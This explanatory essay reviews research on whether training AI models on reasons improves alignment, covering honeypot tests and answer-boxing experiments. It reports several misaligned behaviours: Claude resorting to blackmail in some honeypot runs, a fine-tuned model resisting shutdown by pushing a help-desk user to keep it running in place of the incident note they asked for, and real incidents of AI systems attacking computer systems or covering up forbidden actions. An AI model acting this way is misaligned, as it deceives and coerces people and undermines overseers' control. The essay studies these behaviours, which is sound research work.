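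The team tested whether improvements from fine-tuning last through later training. They ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already learned the constitution from documents. The versions that started with better scores kept their advantage.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than giving only examples of good conduct, and that doing both appears to work best. Their experiments support the first claim more than the second. The gains from different methods added up, but adding a second method usually meant adding data too. The advice dataset combines principles and examples in the same responses, so it can't show what either contributes alone.

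Greater variety in training helped even when it had nothing to do with reasons. In one experiment, the team added descriptions of tools that were never useful to its reinforcement-learning tasks and made the system prompts more varied, but left the users' requests unchanged. The model still improved faster on the honeypots, by a small but significant amount. The good conduct it had learned in plain conversations probably came to depend less on how a conversation is set up.

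### A test with an irrelevant sentence

The effect of reasons is hard to isolate in data as rich as Anthropic's. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) looked for the same effect with a much simpler behaviour, the common mathematical convention of putting the final answer in a box.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 150 elementary word problems with boxed answers. Then they tested it on other kinds of prompt, such as factual questions and requests for gift ideas or technical help. In some versions of the training data, every response began with the same added sentence and was otherwise unchanged.

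| Sentence at the start of each training response | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same statement, with no direct training on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

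All 150 examples fit both "box every answer" and "box answers to mathematics problems", just as the four hotel messages fit both urgency and grammar. The mathematics rule is more plausible given how people normally use boxes, so the low score with no added sentence is not really a failure to learn. The word "always" in the added sentence makes it clear that the rule covers every answer.

De la Fuente and Conmy call the sentence a reason, but it only states the rule and doesn't explain why anyone would want a box. The experiment therefore tests explanations that state the rule covering the cases. An explanation such as "a program will collect whatever is in the box" would be closer to the ethical arguments in the advice data, and a model would have to work out for itself that it applies to gift ideas.

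The training probably works because a model that has just written that it always boxes its answers tends to then box one. When de la Fuente and Conmy started the model's response with that sentence, boxing became more likely. Training on the boxed answer itself was unnecessary, as the third row of the table shows. The sentence also did not have to come first. A related model, Qwen3.5-4B, boxed 95.6% of its answers after training on 750 examples with the sentence in any of the first five positions.

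Anthropic's advice data may work partly in the same way. In the printed honeypot response with more ethical reasoning, the assistant wrote that it was "explicitly opposed to deception", repeating the passage the team had deleted from the system prompt. A model trained on such responses could learn to write down a policy of honesty and then follow it. This would still be useful, but it would depend on the model writing the policy before it acts.

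An irrelevant sentence that never mentions boxes produced 52 points of the 84-point rise from 10.3% to 94.5%, or about 62%. Something other than the rule stated in the added sentence must have caused that part. In experiments by Dhaini and colleagues, unrelated explanations in prompts similarly kept about half of the gain.

De la Fuente and Conmy do not have an explanation. They note that the sentence about a larger set of problems may not be irrelevant, because it may encourage the model to treat any request as a problem with a formatted answer. Alternatively, the model may have learned to begin every response with the same sentence. In training, a boxed answer always followed that sentence, so repeating it in response to a question about gifts could make a box more likely whatever the sentence meant. Counting how often each sentence appeared in the model's answers to the test questions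 would help to decide between these explanations.

The measured effect of the rule's content also depends heavily on the choice of control. Stating the rule beat the most effective irrelevant sentence by 32 points and the least effective ones by 70 or more. It beat every alternative, so the content matters, but using a single control sentence would have given a misleading estimate of how much.

Kutasov and colleagues report no comparable control for their advice data. For such a control, Claude could rewrite the responses with equally long and careful reasoning about something irrelevant to the ethics, such as the history of power grids. If training on these responses lowered the misalignment rate to 8%, for example, more than half of the improvement would have come from something other than the ethical reasons.

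### Two tests in which every version gives reasons

De la Fuente and Conmy also tried two richer behaviours, concern for animals and resistance to shutdown, both with Qwen3.5-4B. GPT-4.1 wrote a response to each training prompt, then rewrote it to make the reasons for the behaviour more explicit. To create a third version, which they call "stripped", a model kept the rewritten response's recommendations but replaced those reasons with others.

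One user asks whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it outdoors. The rewritten response recommends moving it because spiders may have experiences that matter morally, while the stripped response recommends moving it because that avoids mess. Both also mention that spiders control pests. Since the stripped version still gives practical reasons, the comparison shows the effect of moral reasons relative to practical ones. It can't show what happens when a model learns from advice without any reasons.

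On 200 new prompts, the models trained on the first and rewritten responses expressed more concern for animals than the stripped model or the original Qwen model did. They did not bring animals into answers about programming or factual science, where the subject would have been out of place.

However, the scoring favours the moral reasons. A judge model rated each response from 0 to 5 for concern about animal welfare, and the stripping had removed that concern from the training data. A model could give the same advice about spiders and score lower because it mentioned mess instead of suffering. The result therefore shows that models learn to voice the reasons they see in training, but not whether those reasons improve the advice. A judge could test for better advice by scoring only what the model recommends.

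Separating reasons from behaviour is harder still for resistance to shutdown, because the behaviour is the model arguing for its own continued operation. When asked whether it wants to keep answering questions, the model says yes in the rewritten response and explains that shutdown would lose shared history and interrupt projects. The stripped response removes "I want" but still recommends continuing and mentions the lost history and interrupted projects. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the stripped responses and GPT-4.1 wrote the rewritten ones, so a difference in style could also have affected the results.

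Training on the rewritten data produced the strongest resistance in 36 simulated conversations about shutdown or replacement, each up to eight turns long. In one, the model was a university help-desk assistant, and the user repeatedly asked it for a short incident note. It kept recommending instead that the university leave it running during a change of accounts, and cited the troubleshooting history it would lose. De la Fuente and Conmy describe this as a comparison between different forms and strengths of argument. The result also shows that reasons can strengthen an unwanted behaviour, so anyone who trains on reasons has to check that they are good ones.

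### Better generalisation that is still often poor

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the team that studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This need not contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, which shows that some training data generalises better than other data on particular tests. The paper also reports plenty of poor generalisation. For example, training on 10,000 well-behaved transcripts removed only a third of the misbehaviour in nearly identical situations. The most successful training on documents and stories worked much better, but the model still resorted to blackmail in about one run in five.

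Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the newer Claude models involved had probably learned from reasons as well as examples. This training was not enough to prevent the incidents, but nobody knows how much it helped because nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models.

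The two assessments also cover different situations. A honeypot gives a percentage for situations that somebody thought to build, while incidents in real use tend to come from situations nobody anticipated. Unanticipated situations matter more for judging whether training on reasons generalises, so Lindsey's judgement deserves considerable weight even though it isn't a controlled experiment.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If training on reasons works mainly because a model writes down a principle and then follows it, the training may have less effect on a model that settles on an action before it writes anything. Researchers could check this by running the boxing and honeypot tests on models that have to answer without first stating a rule or reason.

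### What carries over to prompts

The boxing experiment supports premise 3 when the examples don't show how broadly a rule applies. For example, if a hotel's examples of urgent complaints all concern loud music, they don't show whether other noise complaints are urgent too.

Stating the rule can also work without training. De la Fuente and Conmy gave six open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7, the beginning of a response that limited boxed answers to certain subjects, such as mathematics or gifts. All six boxed more answers in the subjects named. They were less reliable at leaving boxes out, and some still boxed mathematics answers after the words "not math". A hotel might therefore do better to write "Label lost luggage routine" than "Do not label lost luggage urgent", though it would have to test this on its own messages.

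The size of Anthropic's improvements does not carry over to prompting. The 3 million tokens of advice are nearly three times as long as the longest prompt that GPT-6 Astra accepts, and they were meant to change how a model behaves when the prompt doesn't mention the principle. Someone writing a prompt has an easier task, because they can include the reason every time. Anthropic had to delete its extra passage about honesty and train on the resulting responses because other people would write the prompts for the finished model, but a hotel that controls its own prompt can leave such a passage in.

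If every training response gives a reason before the label, the model will probably do the same for each new message, which takes longer and uses more output tokens. Putting the rule in the prompt instead lets the model respond with only the label. But this loses any benefit of writing the rule down before answering, which may have been most of the benefit in the boxing experiment.

If the hotel decides to fine-tune, it could train one model on its labelled messages alone, one on the same messages with the noise rule at the start of each response, and one with an unrelated sentence there, such as the hotel's opening hours. The test messages should include noises missing from the training data, like a barking dog or a faulty alarm. They should also include quiet requests that are not urgent, since a model that labels everything urgent would get every noise complaint right.
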